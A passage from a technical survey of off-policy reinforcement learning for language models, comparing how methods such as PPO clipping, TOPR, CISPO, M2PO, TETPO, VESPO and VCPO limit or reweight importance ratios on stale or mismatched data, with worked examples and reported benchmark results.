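| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | r | Raises the probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 0 | None |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0 | None |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | r | Lowers the probability |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | r, with no upper limit | Lowers a probability that has risen |

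For each sign of the advantage, PPO's gradient is zero on only one side of the clipping range, although *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes it as zero everywhere outside the range. On the other side, the update moves the ratio back towards 1, so limiting policy movement doesn't require blocking it. However, this rule doesn't fully limit variance, because a token from a failed response with a ratio of 20 gets a weight of 20. According to *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), implementations usually prevent such large weights with dual clipping, an extra limit for tokens with negative advantage.

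### The rules applied to one batch

The batch from the section on measurement had ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 20.

| Rule | ESS | Share of total weight on the ratio of 20 | Part of that sample's gradient removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7 of 8 | 77% | None |
| Truncation at 8 | 2.8 of 8 | 57% | 60% |
| Truncation at 2 | 6.3 of 8 | 25% | 90% |
| Masking above 8 | 5.8 of 7 | 0% | 100% |
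| PPO's clip, all advantages positive | 5.1 of 6 | 0% | 100% |
| PPO's clip, all advantages negative | 1.6 of 6 | 79% | None |

Truncating the ratios at 8 still leaves one sample with more than half the weight. When every advantage is negative, PPO's clip concentrates the weight slightly more, because it drops the ratios of 0.2 and 0.5 and keeps the ratio of 20.

### The bias that a limit introduces

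A more even set of weights comes at the cost of a wrong average. If f is the quantity to be averaged, an upper limit of c lowers the expected estimate by

Truncation: E_π[ max(0, 1 − c/w) · f ]

Masking: E_π[ f, counted only where w > c ]

Masking removes the whole contribution of any sample whose ratio exceeds the limit, while truncation keeps the fraction c/w of it. The difference hardly matters when the ratio is very large. In the earlier example, where a rare event with a ratio of 10,000 is the only source of reward, the correct expected reward is 0.01. Truncation at 8 gives 0.000008 and masking gives zero. Larger batches don't reduce the error, because the limit stays the same. Both methods mainly suppress behaviour that the policy has just learned, since that is where the ratios are highest.

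Limits also create a bias that has nothing to do with which answers are good. Return to the two-answer example, where μ gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and π gives A 0.8, and suppose that both answers now earn a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the expected gradient should be zero. The gradient of log π with respect to A's logit is 0.2 for a sample of A and −0.8 for a sample of B. The full ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 give

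0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0

Truncation at 1 gives

0.5 × 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.06

The update therefore lowers A's probability, moving the learning policy back towards the sampling policy μ. Masking ratios above 1 gives a stronger pull of −0.16. If both rewards were −1, the same terms would push the learning policy further from μ.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift and consider it the main cause of instability under training-inference mismatch. Pulling a model towards a fixed set of text does little harm. But in online training, the generator receives the trainer's new weights after each update, so each round of drift builds on the last.

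Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it when the limits apply to token ratios. The expected advantage is still above zero after a promising opening and below zero after a mistake, so the direction of the drift varies by position. Han and Hu show that the drift disappears with sequence ratios, where the group mean cancels any constant in the reward even if the trainer truncates or masks the ratios.

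### Truncation before and after language models

In *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), Bai, Ye and colleagues trace truncation to a 2008 paper by the statistician Ionides. Le Roux and colleagues point to two later uses in reinforcement learning. Retrace (2016), which estimates the value of actions from old data, caps each ratio at 1 before multiplying the ratios along a trajectory, so the product can shrink but not grow. V-trace (2018), from the asynchronous training system IMPALA, uses one cap for the ratio that weights each step's correction and another for the ratios that carry later corrections back to earlier steps.

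Le Roux and colleagues adapted truncation to language models in an algorithm called TOPR, which sets different limits for successes and failures. It gives every successful response a weight of 1 and weights each failed response by its sequence ratio, capped at 1.

The weight for failures must be able to fall to zero. Log-probability has no lower limit, so if a failure kept even a small fixed weight, training could keep lowering its probability forever, and Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has no maximum. Successes, by contrast, can get too little weight. If the learning policy has become unlikely to write a good answer, that answer's ratio is near zero, so with ordinary importance weights the policy would take a long time to recover it.

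Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with uncapped ratios by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school maths, using answers the original model had generated. Both did equally well at first, although the gradient norm kept growing with uncapped ratios. The software's default limit on the gradient norm hid much of the difference. They then raised that limit from 1 to 100 and the share of failures in the data from about 33 to 60 per cent. TOPR still improved on the original model, while uncapped ratios raised the share of bad solutions from 12 to 31 per cent. Capping the ratios may therefore add little in a run that already limits its gradient norm tightly.

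The AI company MiniMax turned to truncation for a different reason. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a run with 16 updates per batch in which GRPO failed to teach the model to reason at length. MiniMax traced the failure to PPO's clip, which removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" after the first update, so they contributed nothing to the other 15. These words often mark a change of direction in a solution. The untrained model rarely used them, so a small increase in probability, such as from 0.010 to 0.013, produced a large ratio (1.3 in this example).

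MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, caps the token ratio from above and keeps the gradient:

weight = min(r, 1 + ε_high)

On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched the AIME 2024 accuracy of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, in half as many training steps. MiniMax used CISPO again for a later family of models, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among that year's algorithms.

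CISPO also removes PPO's limit on policy movement. If a successful token's probability has already risen fivefold, CISPO keeps pushing it up at the capped weight, whereas PPO would stop. The *MiniMax-M1* comparison shows that CISPO learned faster, but it doesn't test how old the data can be before the lack of a limit matters. Other runs without a clip learned quickly on very stale data and later collapsed.

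### Masking tokens or whole responses

Masking suits ratios that are extreme because of an error. If rounding in the generator produced a ratio of 50, truncation at 8 would still multiply the sample's gradient by 8, even though the ratio is meaningless. But masking discards useful training signal when the ratio is high because the policy has learned something.

IcePop, a method for mixture-of-experts models, gives zero weight to any token whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Marek and Ryabinin explain that it applies this mask only to the mismatch between generator and trainer, and uses PPO's clip for the difference between policy versions. A token can therefore pass the mask no matter how stale it is. In the earlier example, the mask would check the mismatch factor of 1.04 and the clip would check the staleness factor of 1.25.

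DeepSeek-V3.2 masks whole responses. According to Huang and colleagues, it discards a response if the geometric mean of its token ratios crosses a threshold and its advantage is negative. Successful responses stay in the update, so the rule can't discard a newly learned solution, but it also doesn't limit extreme ratios in those responses.

### Clipping around a more recent policy

When data are stale, PPO's clip may block a token before the trainer has taken any step on it. Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, and the current policy already gives it 0.15 when the batch arrives. The ratio is 1.5, so if the advantage is positive, the token contributes no gradient. The clip is meant to limit the size of the new update, but here it blocks the token because the data are old.

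*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* separated these two roles, and AReaL adopted the idea. The method adds a proximal policy, which is a recent snapshot of the learning policy, and maximises

(π_prox/μ) · min( A·π/π_prox, A·clip(π/π_prox, 1−ε, 1+ε) )

In the example, π_prox is 0.15. If the next update raises π to 0.16, the ratio inside the clip is 0.16/0.15 = 1.07, which is within the limit. The token's full weight is 1.5 × 1.07 = 1.6, the same as π/μ. The token-level correction for stale data is therefore complete, and the clip depends only on how far π has moved since the snapshot.

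The factor π_prox/μ is unbounded. If μ gave a token probability 0.001 and π_prox gives it 0.02, the token has a weight of about 20, whether the advantage is positive or negative. A separate proximal policy allows updates on stale data but doesn't control the variance they add, so the factor usually needs a cap as well. Huang and colleagues list AReaL among the systems that truncate their ratios.

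Bai and colleagues compared several of these rules on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The table shows each method's final score, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Online shopping (WebShop) | Text-based cooking game | Using apps (AppWorld) | Navigation (BabyAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped token ratios | 40.9 | 21.8 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Truncated token ratios | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
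| Sequence ratios with masking | 47.3 | 97.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Token ratios with clipping around a proximal policy | 74.8 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 1.8 |

Truncated token ratios scored zero in every run on three of the four tasks, worse than no limit. Drift is a likely reason. When Bai and colleagues combined truncation with score centering, a correction that cancels drift, the average rose from 0 to 52.2 per cent on the shopping task and from 19.8 to 92.1 on the cooking game. Proximal clipping did best among the methods in the table, perhaps because it also limits how far the policy moves. For some methods, scores varied widely between runs. On the shopping task, the standard deviation was 36 points for uncapped ratios and 41 for masked sequence ratios, but 0.3 for proximal clipping.

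### A sweep of limits on very stale data

Huang and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen limit is enough to keep training on stale data stable. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on their grade-school maths task, GSM8K, with data up to 12 updates old. They tried truncation and masking, each with limits of 2 and 8, on token ratios, sequence ratios and the geometric mean.

| Rule | Outcome |
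|---|---|
| Truncating sequence ratios at 8 | Delayed collapse longest |
| Masking sequence ratios | Discarded nearly every response at both limits, so training failed |
| Token-level rules | Sometimes less brittle, but unstable and sensitive to the limit |
| Masking by geometric mean | Discarded every response and left nothing to train on |

No setting reliably prevented collapse. Truncating the weights at 2 makes them more even than truncating at 8, but training lasted longer with truncation at 8. The bias added by the tighter cap may have outweighed the reduction in noise.

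The failure of sequence masking probably has little to do with large ratios. Ratios are never negative and average 1 under the sampling policy, so on average no more than one response in eight can have a ratio above 8. Huang and colleagues' masks discard ratios outside an interval, so if the recorded probabilities were accurate, most of the discarded responses must have had ratios below it. Under the log-normal model, an interval from 1/8 to 8 would keep about 23 per cent of responses in the earlier 8,000-token example. With four times the per-token divergence, it would keep about 0.6 per cent, and nearly all the others would have ratios below 1/8. Masking only the high ratios would keep these low-ratio responses.

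The sweep tested only two limits on one small model, using GPUs prone to training-inference mismatch. Fixed limits might still work with less stale data, although truncation at 8 also failed in the 7-billion-parameter run on other hardware. Huang and colleagues add that larger models and lower numerical precision widen the distribution of ratios, so a limit that works in one run may need retuning in another.

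### Limits that depend on entropy

A single threshold also treats very different tokens alike. Ratios naturally vary more at positions where the next token is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues argue that a fixed limit therefore discards ordinary changes at those positions and accepts abnormal ones where the next token is predictable.

They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the sampling policy's next-token distribution. If an update changes the logits by amounts that differ by at most R, they prove that

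E_μ[ (log r)² ] ≤ R(e^R − 1) · H

The bound shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain. It is only an upper bound, but in the reported runs the average size of the log-ratio also rose with entropy. Entropy and the average log-ratio size both jumped when an asynchronous system changed the generator's weights mid-response.

Their rule, called ENTR, keeps a token if

(log r)² / (H + ε) ≤ τ

where τ sets the strictness and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With τ = 1, the accepted range depends on entropy as follows.

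| Entropy | Accepted ratios |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 to 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 4.11 |

Suppose the generator gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001. The entropy is about 0.008, and the rule accepts ratios from 0.91 to 1.09. If the generator draws the unlikely token and the trainer gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 1.5 and the rule masks it. The two probabilities differ by only 0.0005, but dividing by such a small probability produces a large ratio. A fixed interval from 0.5 to 2 would keep the token.

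ENTR does not distinguish such an error from real learning. If the policy has just learned a useful word at a position where the old policy gave nearly all its probability to another word, the ratio will be high and the entropy low, so the rule will discard the useful word. The wide limits at uncertain positions also have less effect than they appear to, because Zhao and colleagues keep PPO's clip on the same ratio, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28. A token with a ratio of 3 may pass the entropy test, but it still has no gradient if its response succeeded. Of the extra tokens that pass, only those whose updates move the ratio back towards 1 affect training.

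ENTR still did well on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require searching through many documents. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 37.3 per cent with ENTR, compared with 28.9 with ordinary asynchronous GRPO, 32.5 with IcePop and 38.6 with synchronous training. Compared with using a fixed limit, keeping more high-entropy tokens raised the score by 2.6 points, removing more low-entropy ones raised it by 2.2, and doing both raised it by 4.8.

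Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the number of tokens ENTR masks could explain its results. On maths problems with tool use, they set each method's limit so that it masked 0.07 per cent of tokens in the same initial batch. The methods they compared included M2PO, which adapts its mask to the batch.

| Method | Share of tokens masked later | Average entropy of masked tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
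| IcePop | 19.16% | 3.47 | 65.3% |
| M2PO | 0.24% | 1.89 | 94.4% |
| ENTR | 0.12% | 0.11 | 95.7% |

IcePop's mask grew until it removed nearly a fifth of the tokens, mostly at uncertain positions. A growing mask may result from a failing run as well as cause one, since diverging policies push more ratios past any fixed limit. The comparison between ENTR and M2PO is cleaner because neither method's mask grew much. In that comparison, ENTR led by only 1.3 points.

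ENTR adds little training time because the generator already has the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. A training step took 515 seconds with ENTR, compared with 491 for ordinary asynchronous GRPO and 1,356 for synchronous GRPO. Final scores changed by at most about two points as τ ranged from 0.7 to 1.6. Runs stayed stable with data up to 30 policy versions old, though reward fell as the data got older.

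### Reversing the ratio in successful responses

Wang and colleagues object to the weights that remain after PPO's clipping. Because all tokens in a GRPO response share one advantage, the ratio determines which ones get the largest updates. In a successful response, a token whose probability has risen gets more weight than one whose probability has fallen. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 under the old policy to 0.1 under the current one, its weight is only 1/9, although it is the token whose probability most needs to be raised. They believe this weighting makes the model overconfident and repetitive.

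Their algorithm, ASPO, replaces r with 1/r for tokens with positive advantage, so the token in the example gets a weight of 9. PPO's clip still removes these tokens when their ratios are too high. Because 1/r can be very large when r is close to zero, ASPO also truncates the reversed weights. Without that cap, reversal would make the weights in the eight-weight batch less even. If all eight advantages were positive, PPO and ASPO would keep the same six samples, but their ESS would fall from 5.1 under PPO to 3.8 under ASPO.

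Wang and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that a shared advantage stops the ratio from working as a correction. Han and Hu show that replacing each token's own advantage with the reward of the whole response leaves the expected token-level gradient unchanged, so the ratio still corrects for the choice of token. Reversing the ratio adds a deliberate bias in favour of tokens that are less likely under the current policy than under the policy that sampled them. TOPR's fixed weight of 1 for successful responses has a similar purpose but is less aggressive.

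ASPO raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 61.6 to 65.0 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 68.8 to 71.8 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. Entropy also fell more slowly than with GRPO. Setting every ratio to 1 gave about the same final accuracy as GRPO, which suggests that the correction had little effect in these runs. The runs used four updates per batch, and the average ratio over a response was about 1.0004. With much older data, many more tokens from successful responses would have ratios near zero, and ASPO would give all of them its maximum weight.

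## Adjusting the correction and the step size to the measured variance

The spread of the importance ratios changes as a run progresses, so a fixed limit that suits one stage may be too loose or too tight at another. Most methods in this section measure the spread in each batch and adjust to it. The exception is VESPO, which reweights each response with a fixed formula derived from a limit on variance.

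| Method | What it measures | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| POIS | Order-2 Rényi divergence | A penalty in the objective |
| M2PO | Mean squared log-ratio of tokens | The number of masked tokens |
| P3O | ESS of token ratios | A cap on the weights and a KL penalty |
| TETPO | ESS of sequence ratios for each prompt | A power applied to every ratio |
| VESPO | Each response's sequence ratio | That response's weight |
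| VCPO | ESS of sequence ratios in the batch | The learning rate |

### Penalising divergence in the objective

The forerunner of these methods is POIS, which Metelli and colleagues designed for control tasks. It maximises the lower confidence limit described earlier:

(1/N) Σ w(y_i) R(y_i) − λ √(exp(D2)/N)

Here λ is M√((1−δ)/δ), where M is the largest possible reward and 1−δ is the confidence level. POIS collects N trajectories and takes gradient steps on this objective, choosing the size of each step by line search. It collects new data when the objective stops improving. The penalty therefore determines how far the policy can move on one batch.

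In the two-answer example, the sampling policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and only answer A earns a reward. Without a penalty, the best policy always chooses A. With a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.2, λ is 2. For a batch of four samples, the expected objective peaks when the learning policy gives A a probability of 0.79. With 100 samples, the penalty is a fifth as large, and the objective peaks when A's probability is 1, as it does without a penalty.

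On a pole-balancing task, POIS performed best with δ = 0.4. Setting δ to 0.2 kept the ESS high but made POIS too cautious to reach the best policy, while values near 1 weakened the penalty, lowered the ESS and hurt performance. With neural-network policies, POIS scored slightly below TRPO on all four tasks in the comparison. Metelli and colleagues point out that POIS cannot give credit to good actions in bad trajectories because it weights whole trajectories.

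POIS doesn't suit long language-model responses, because the penalty would exceed any possible reward and estimating D2 takes a lot of compute. The newer methods need only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### M2PO masks tokens until the average is acceptable

M2PO, from Zheng and colleagues, limits the mean squared log-ratio across a batch. It considers only tokens that the update would push further from the sampling policy, which are those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. The algorithm has three steps:

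1. Calculate (log r)² for each of these tokens.
2. If the mean is above 0.04, mask the token with the largest value.
3. Repeat until the mean of the remaining tokens is at most 0.04.

All other tokens keep their ordinary ratio as a weight.

The rule never masks a token whose squared log-ratio is at most 0.04, because the mean falls below the threshold by the time only such tokens remain. It therefore always keeps tokens with ratios between about 0.82 and 1.22, which is close to PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Outside that range, whether a token is masked depends on the rest of the batch.

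Because M2PO averages over the whole batch, it can keep an isolated extreme ratio. Suppose the eight ratios from the earlier batch belong to tokens with positive advantages. M2PO masks the tokens with ratios of 20 and 1.5, as PPO's clip would. If the batch also has 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.05, M2PO masks only the token with a ratio of 20. With 300 such tokens instead of 100, the mean squared log-ratio is 0.033, which is below the threshold, so M2PO masks nothing.

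Zheng and colleagues justify the threshold with the bound χ²(π‖μ) ≤ R² × (mean squared log-ratio), which assumes that every ratio lies between 1/R and R. The proof uses the inequality |r − 1| ≤ |log r| · exp(|log r|). The exponential is at most R, so squaring both sides and averaging gives the bound. At the threshold of 0.04, the bound is 0.09 if R is 1.5 but 16 if R is 20.

M2PO doesn't enforce any value of R. Its average also leaves out tokens whose ratios are on the other side of 1, although the bound requires an average over all tokens. If all eight advantages in the batch were negative, M2PO would mask the tokens with ratios of 0.2 and 0.5 and keep the token with a ratio of 20 at full weight. The theorem shows why the mean squared log-ratio is a sensible quantity to control, but it doesn't guarantee that M2PO's weights have low variance.

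The experiments provide stronger support. Zheng and colleagues trained six models on maths problems with data at least 256 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
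| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, M2PO masked 0.06 per cent of tokens, compared with 1.22 per cent for GRPO. M2PO's rate was close to the 0.05 per cent that GRPO clipped on fresh data.

M2PO with old data beat GRPO with fresh data on some models, but the two runs use different algorithms, so the lead can't be credited to the older data. A cleaner test used M2PO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B at five levels of staleness from 0 to 256. Older data slowed the start of training, but all five runs reached nearly the same accuracy. In a separate test on two models, a wide range of thresholds worked about equally well, although a very high threshold led to collapse.

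### P3O lets the effective sample size set the cap

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) adapts P3O, a 2019 method for games and robot control, to language models. P3O calculates the ESS ratio e of the token ratios r in a batch, then weights each token by min(r, e) and multiplies a penalty on the KL divergence from the sampling policy by 1 − e.

If the eight ratios in the earlier batch belonged to tokens, e would be 0.21. Seven tokens would have a weight of 0.21, the eighth would keep its weight of 0.20, and the KL coefficient would be 0.79. P3O therefore makes the weights nearly equal, shrinks the update and pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the data. On fresh data with no mismatch, e is 1 and the KL penalty disappears.

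Fakoor and colleagues tested P3O on an 8-billion-parameter model that generated text in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and trained in BF16. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while P3O remained above it. The data were fresh, so the comparison is evidence about training-inference mismatch, not staleness.

P3O's ESS responds slowly to small, widespread changes because it uses token ratios, which can stay nearly equal while sequence ratios vary greatly. Correction with token ratios may already be failing by the time the token-level ESS ratio falls far. In a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the deviation they measured under truncated token weights began to grow when the ESS ratio fell below one half. By step 30, the deviation was 152 times its initial level.

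### TETPO raises every ratio to a power

TETPO, which Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues released in October 2026, works with sequence ratios. It replaces each ratio w with w^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the ratios unchanged, and a power of 0 makes all the weights equal. For each prompt's group of responses, TETPO chooses the largest α that brings the ESS up to a target:

(Σ w_i^α)² / Σ w_i^(2α) ≥ κG

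G is the number of responses in the group and κ is the target ESS ratio. Lowering α never lowers the ESS, so TETPO can find the right power by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. The table shows the effect of several powers on the eight-weight batch.

| Power | ESS | The ratio of 20 becomes | Its share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 20 | 77% |
| 0.545 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 45% |
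| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 42% |
| 0.27 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 26% |
| 0 | 8.0 | 1 | 12.5% |

A target of 4 therefore needs a power of about 0.545. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues used κ = 0.85 with groups of eight, which gives a target of 6.8. For this batch, that target needs a power of about 0.27.

Tempered weights correct the data towards an intermediate policy instead of the learning policy itself. This policy is proportional to

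μ(y)^(1−α) × π(y)^α

In the two-answer example with α = 0.5, the intermediate policy gives A a probability of 2/3. The estimated reward is then 0.67, compared with 0.5 under no correction and 0.8 under full correction. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues prove that the error is at most the largest reward multiplied by the square root of the chi-square divergence between the intermediate and learning policies. Here that bound is 0.33, and the actual error is 0.13.

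In the log-normal example with responses of 8,000 tokens, TETPO would typically use a power of about 0.15, whereas GSPO's geometric mean amounts to a power of 0.000125. TETPO therefore corrects much more of the mismatch than GSPO while keeping the weights fairly even.

After tempering, TETPO divides the weights by their group's mean. The variance of the weights within the group is then G/ESS − 1, which is at most 1/κ − 1, or 0.18 for κ = 0.85. This limit holds however far apart the policies are, so the tempered ESS can't show that they have diverged. Detecting divergence requires logging the raw ESS or the chosen power as well.

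Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues emphasise that tempering, unlike masking, never sets a weight to zero. But TETPO then applies PPO's clip to the normalised weights, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. In the eight-weight batch at κ = 0.85, the response with a ratio of 20 has a normalised weight of about 2.1, so the clip removes its gradient if the response succeeded.

In the experiments, the age of each response was chosen at random between 1 and 32 updates. The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three runs.

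| Method | Qwen3-Base-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2 | 12.6 |
| GSPO | 39.0 | 16.1 |
| GEPO | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| M2PO | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| TETPO | 44.4 | 18.5 |

The standard deviations between runs were below one point, and TETPO added no measurable time per step. However, the recorded ratios were not exact, because the generator discarded unlikely tokens by top-k and top-p sampling while the log contained token probabilities from before that step. The limit on the weights' variance still applies because it holds for any positive numbers, but the interpretation in terms of an intermediate policy holds only approximately.

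### VESPO fades out extreme ratios smoothly

Tempering keeps raising the weight as the ratio grows, only more slowly. VESPO, which Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, developed at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, makes very large ratios count for almost nothing. Its weight for a response with sequence ratio W is

W^c₁ · exp(c₂(1 − W))

The power term reduces the weight of responses that have become less likely under the learning policy, and the exponential term reduces the weight of those with large ratios. The weight is 1 when W = 1. For responses with positive advantage, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3; for those with negative advantage, c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2.

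| Sequence ratio | Weight if advantage is positive | Weight if advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The formula comes from an optimisation problem. Shen and colleagues look for a distribution Q that stays close to the sampling policy but favours responses with high ratios, so they minimise

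KL(Q‖μ) − α E_Q[log W]

subject to the condition that the average ratio under Q doesn't exceed a limit. To solve it, they add λ times the average ratio to the objective and set the derivative with respect to Q(y) to zero. This gives

log Q = log μ + α log W − λW + constant

so Q is proportional to μ · W^α · exp(−λW). Without the limit on the average ratio, λ is zero and Q is TETPO's intermediate policy. The limit adds the exponential.

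This derivation explains the shape of the formula but not the values of c₁ and c₂. Shen and colleagues chose those by experiment, and VESPO doesn't adjust them to the batch. No weight can exceed 1.24, which keeps the average squared weight below about 1.54 however old the data are, but the weights can still be uneven. In the 8,000-token log-normal example, only about 15 per cent of responses have a ratio between 0.2 and 2, and VESPO would give most of the others very little weight.

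Shen and colleagues varied staleness by splitting each batch of responses into N mini-batches, so the oldest data were N − 1 updates old. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four maths benchmarks. The SAPO method smoothly reduces the weight of extreme token ratios.

| Updates per batch (N) | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
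| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

VESPO's training reward curve was nearly the same at every N, but its benchmark accuracy was eight points lower at N = 64 than at N = 4. Its advantage was smaller on dense models. With eight updates per batch, it led by 1.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tied with SAPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same settings also gave the best results on three coding benchmarks.

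Two variations on VESPO help to explain its stability. Dividing the log-ratio by the response length, as GSPO does, led to collapse around step 350. Using the positive-advantage settings for all responses also made training unstable, because they leave more weight on failed responses with low ratios (0.44 instead of 0.04 at a ratio of 0.2). This agrees with earlier evidence that penalising text the policy would no longer write can cause collapse, so VESPO's success may come as much from weakening those penalties as from lowering variance.

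### Scaling the learning rate with the effective sample size

VCPO, from Huang and colleagues, leaves the weights capped at 8 and takes smaller steps when they become concentrated. Under the 1/ESS rule, the standard deviation of the gradient noise is proportional to 1/√ESS. Multiplying the learning rate by √(ESS/B), where B is the batch size, makes the noise in the update proportional to

√(ESS/B) × 1/√ESS = 1/√B

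which is the noise level of a fresh batch. Huang and colleagues arrive at the rule by analogy with large-batch training, where practitioners using the Adam optimiser often scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They replace the nominal batch size with the ESS.

Since the ESS ratio can be below 1 even without staleness, they divide it by its value on fresh data:

learning rate = η √(ESS ratio / ESS ratio on fresh data)

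The ESS ratio for the eight-weight batch is 0.21. The learning rate falls to 0.46 of its usual level if the fresh-data ratio is 1, and to 0.62 if that ratio is 0.55, as in the tool-use run.

This rule weakens the feedback loop described earlier. In that calculation, uneven weights multiplied the noise's contribution to the divergence by exp(D). The contribution also depends on the square of the learning rate. VCPO multiplies that square by exp(−D), so the two factors cancel. With the same starting values, D would never exceed 1.5.

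The cancellation is less exact in practice because Adam already adjusts its steps to recent gradient sizes, and the ESS doesn't depend on the gradients or the overall size of the weights. The ESS also can't fall below 1, so with 512 responses the rule never cuts the learning rate below 0.044 times its usual level. Without the cap of 8, a single enormous ratio could still cause a damaging update.

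*GAC* (2026) also changes the update instead of the ratios, by reducing movement along directions that align with stale gradients. A trainer could therefore combine it with a method such as M2PO.

### The minimum-variance baseline

VCPO's second component is a baseline that takes the ratios and gradient sizes into account. Write one response's contribution to the gradient as w(R − b)g, where R is the reward, b the baseline and g the gradient of the response's log-probability. With uncapped ratios, a constant b has no effect on the expected gradient, so minimising the variance means minimising

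E_μ[ w² (R − b)² ‖g‖² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E_μ[ w² ‖g‖² R ] / E_μ[ w² ‖g‖² ]

This is an average reward that gives the most weight to the responses that could add the most noise. Huang and colleagues estimate both averages from the batch during training.

Suppose all eight responses in the earlier batch have equally large gradients, and only the two with ratios of 20 and 1 succeed. With the ordinary mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the response with the ratio of 20 contributes 20 × (1 − 0.25) = 15. The new baseline, ignoring the cap, is 401/406.2 = 0.987, which reduces that contribution to 0.26.

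Much of that reduction happens because the response's own reward sets the baseline. If the baseline came only from the other seven responses, it would be 0.16, and the contribution would be 16.8. The proof assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so estimating it from the same batch adds bias. The bias is small unless one response dominates, in which case the baseline removes most of that response's influence, whether or not its reward was informative.

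Computing the baseline would normally need two backward passes, one for the gradient norms and one for the update. Huang and colleagues avoid the second pass by accumulating two sums, Σ wRg and Σ wg, and subtracting b* times the second from the first once b* is known. This uses 14 per cent more memory and adds the extra time per step mentioned earlier, whereas a second pass would double the computation.

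### What VCPO achieved

Huang and colleagues compared VCPO on stale data with synchronous training on three tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Training | Steps | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Synchronous | 400 | 38.4% | 143.2 |
| Countdown | VCPO, lag of 10 | 400 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | Synchronous | 400 | 72.0% | 134.4 |
| MATH-500 | VCPO, lag of 10 | 400 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
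| AIME 2025, with tools | Synchronous | 300 | 26.7% | 420.2 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | VCPO, lag of 2 | 220 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

VCPO saved the most GPU time on AIME 2025, where it needed about 2.5 times fewer GPU hours than synchronous training. Part of that saving came from using fewer steps, because the GPU hours per step differed only by a factor of 1.8 (0.77 for VCPO and 1.40 for synchronous training). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 1.1-point difference in accuracy is too small to show that either method trained a better model.

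VCPO also remained stable at a lag of 128 updates, although the speed gain had levelled off by a lag of 10. On the maths task, the learning-rate rule alone improved stability and accuracy, as the baseline had, and using both worked best. The rule's success is useful evidence because the rule leaves the weights and the baseline unchanged.

The earlier comparison with a constant, lower learning rate doesn't fully test whether adapting the rate to each batch matters, because VCPO's average learning rate may have been much higher. A constant rate equal to that average would be a better control.

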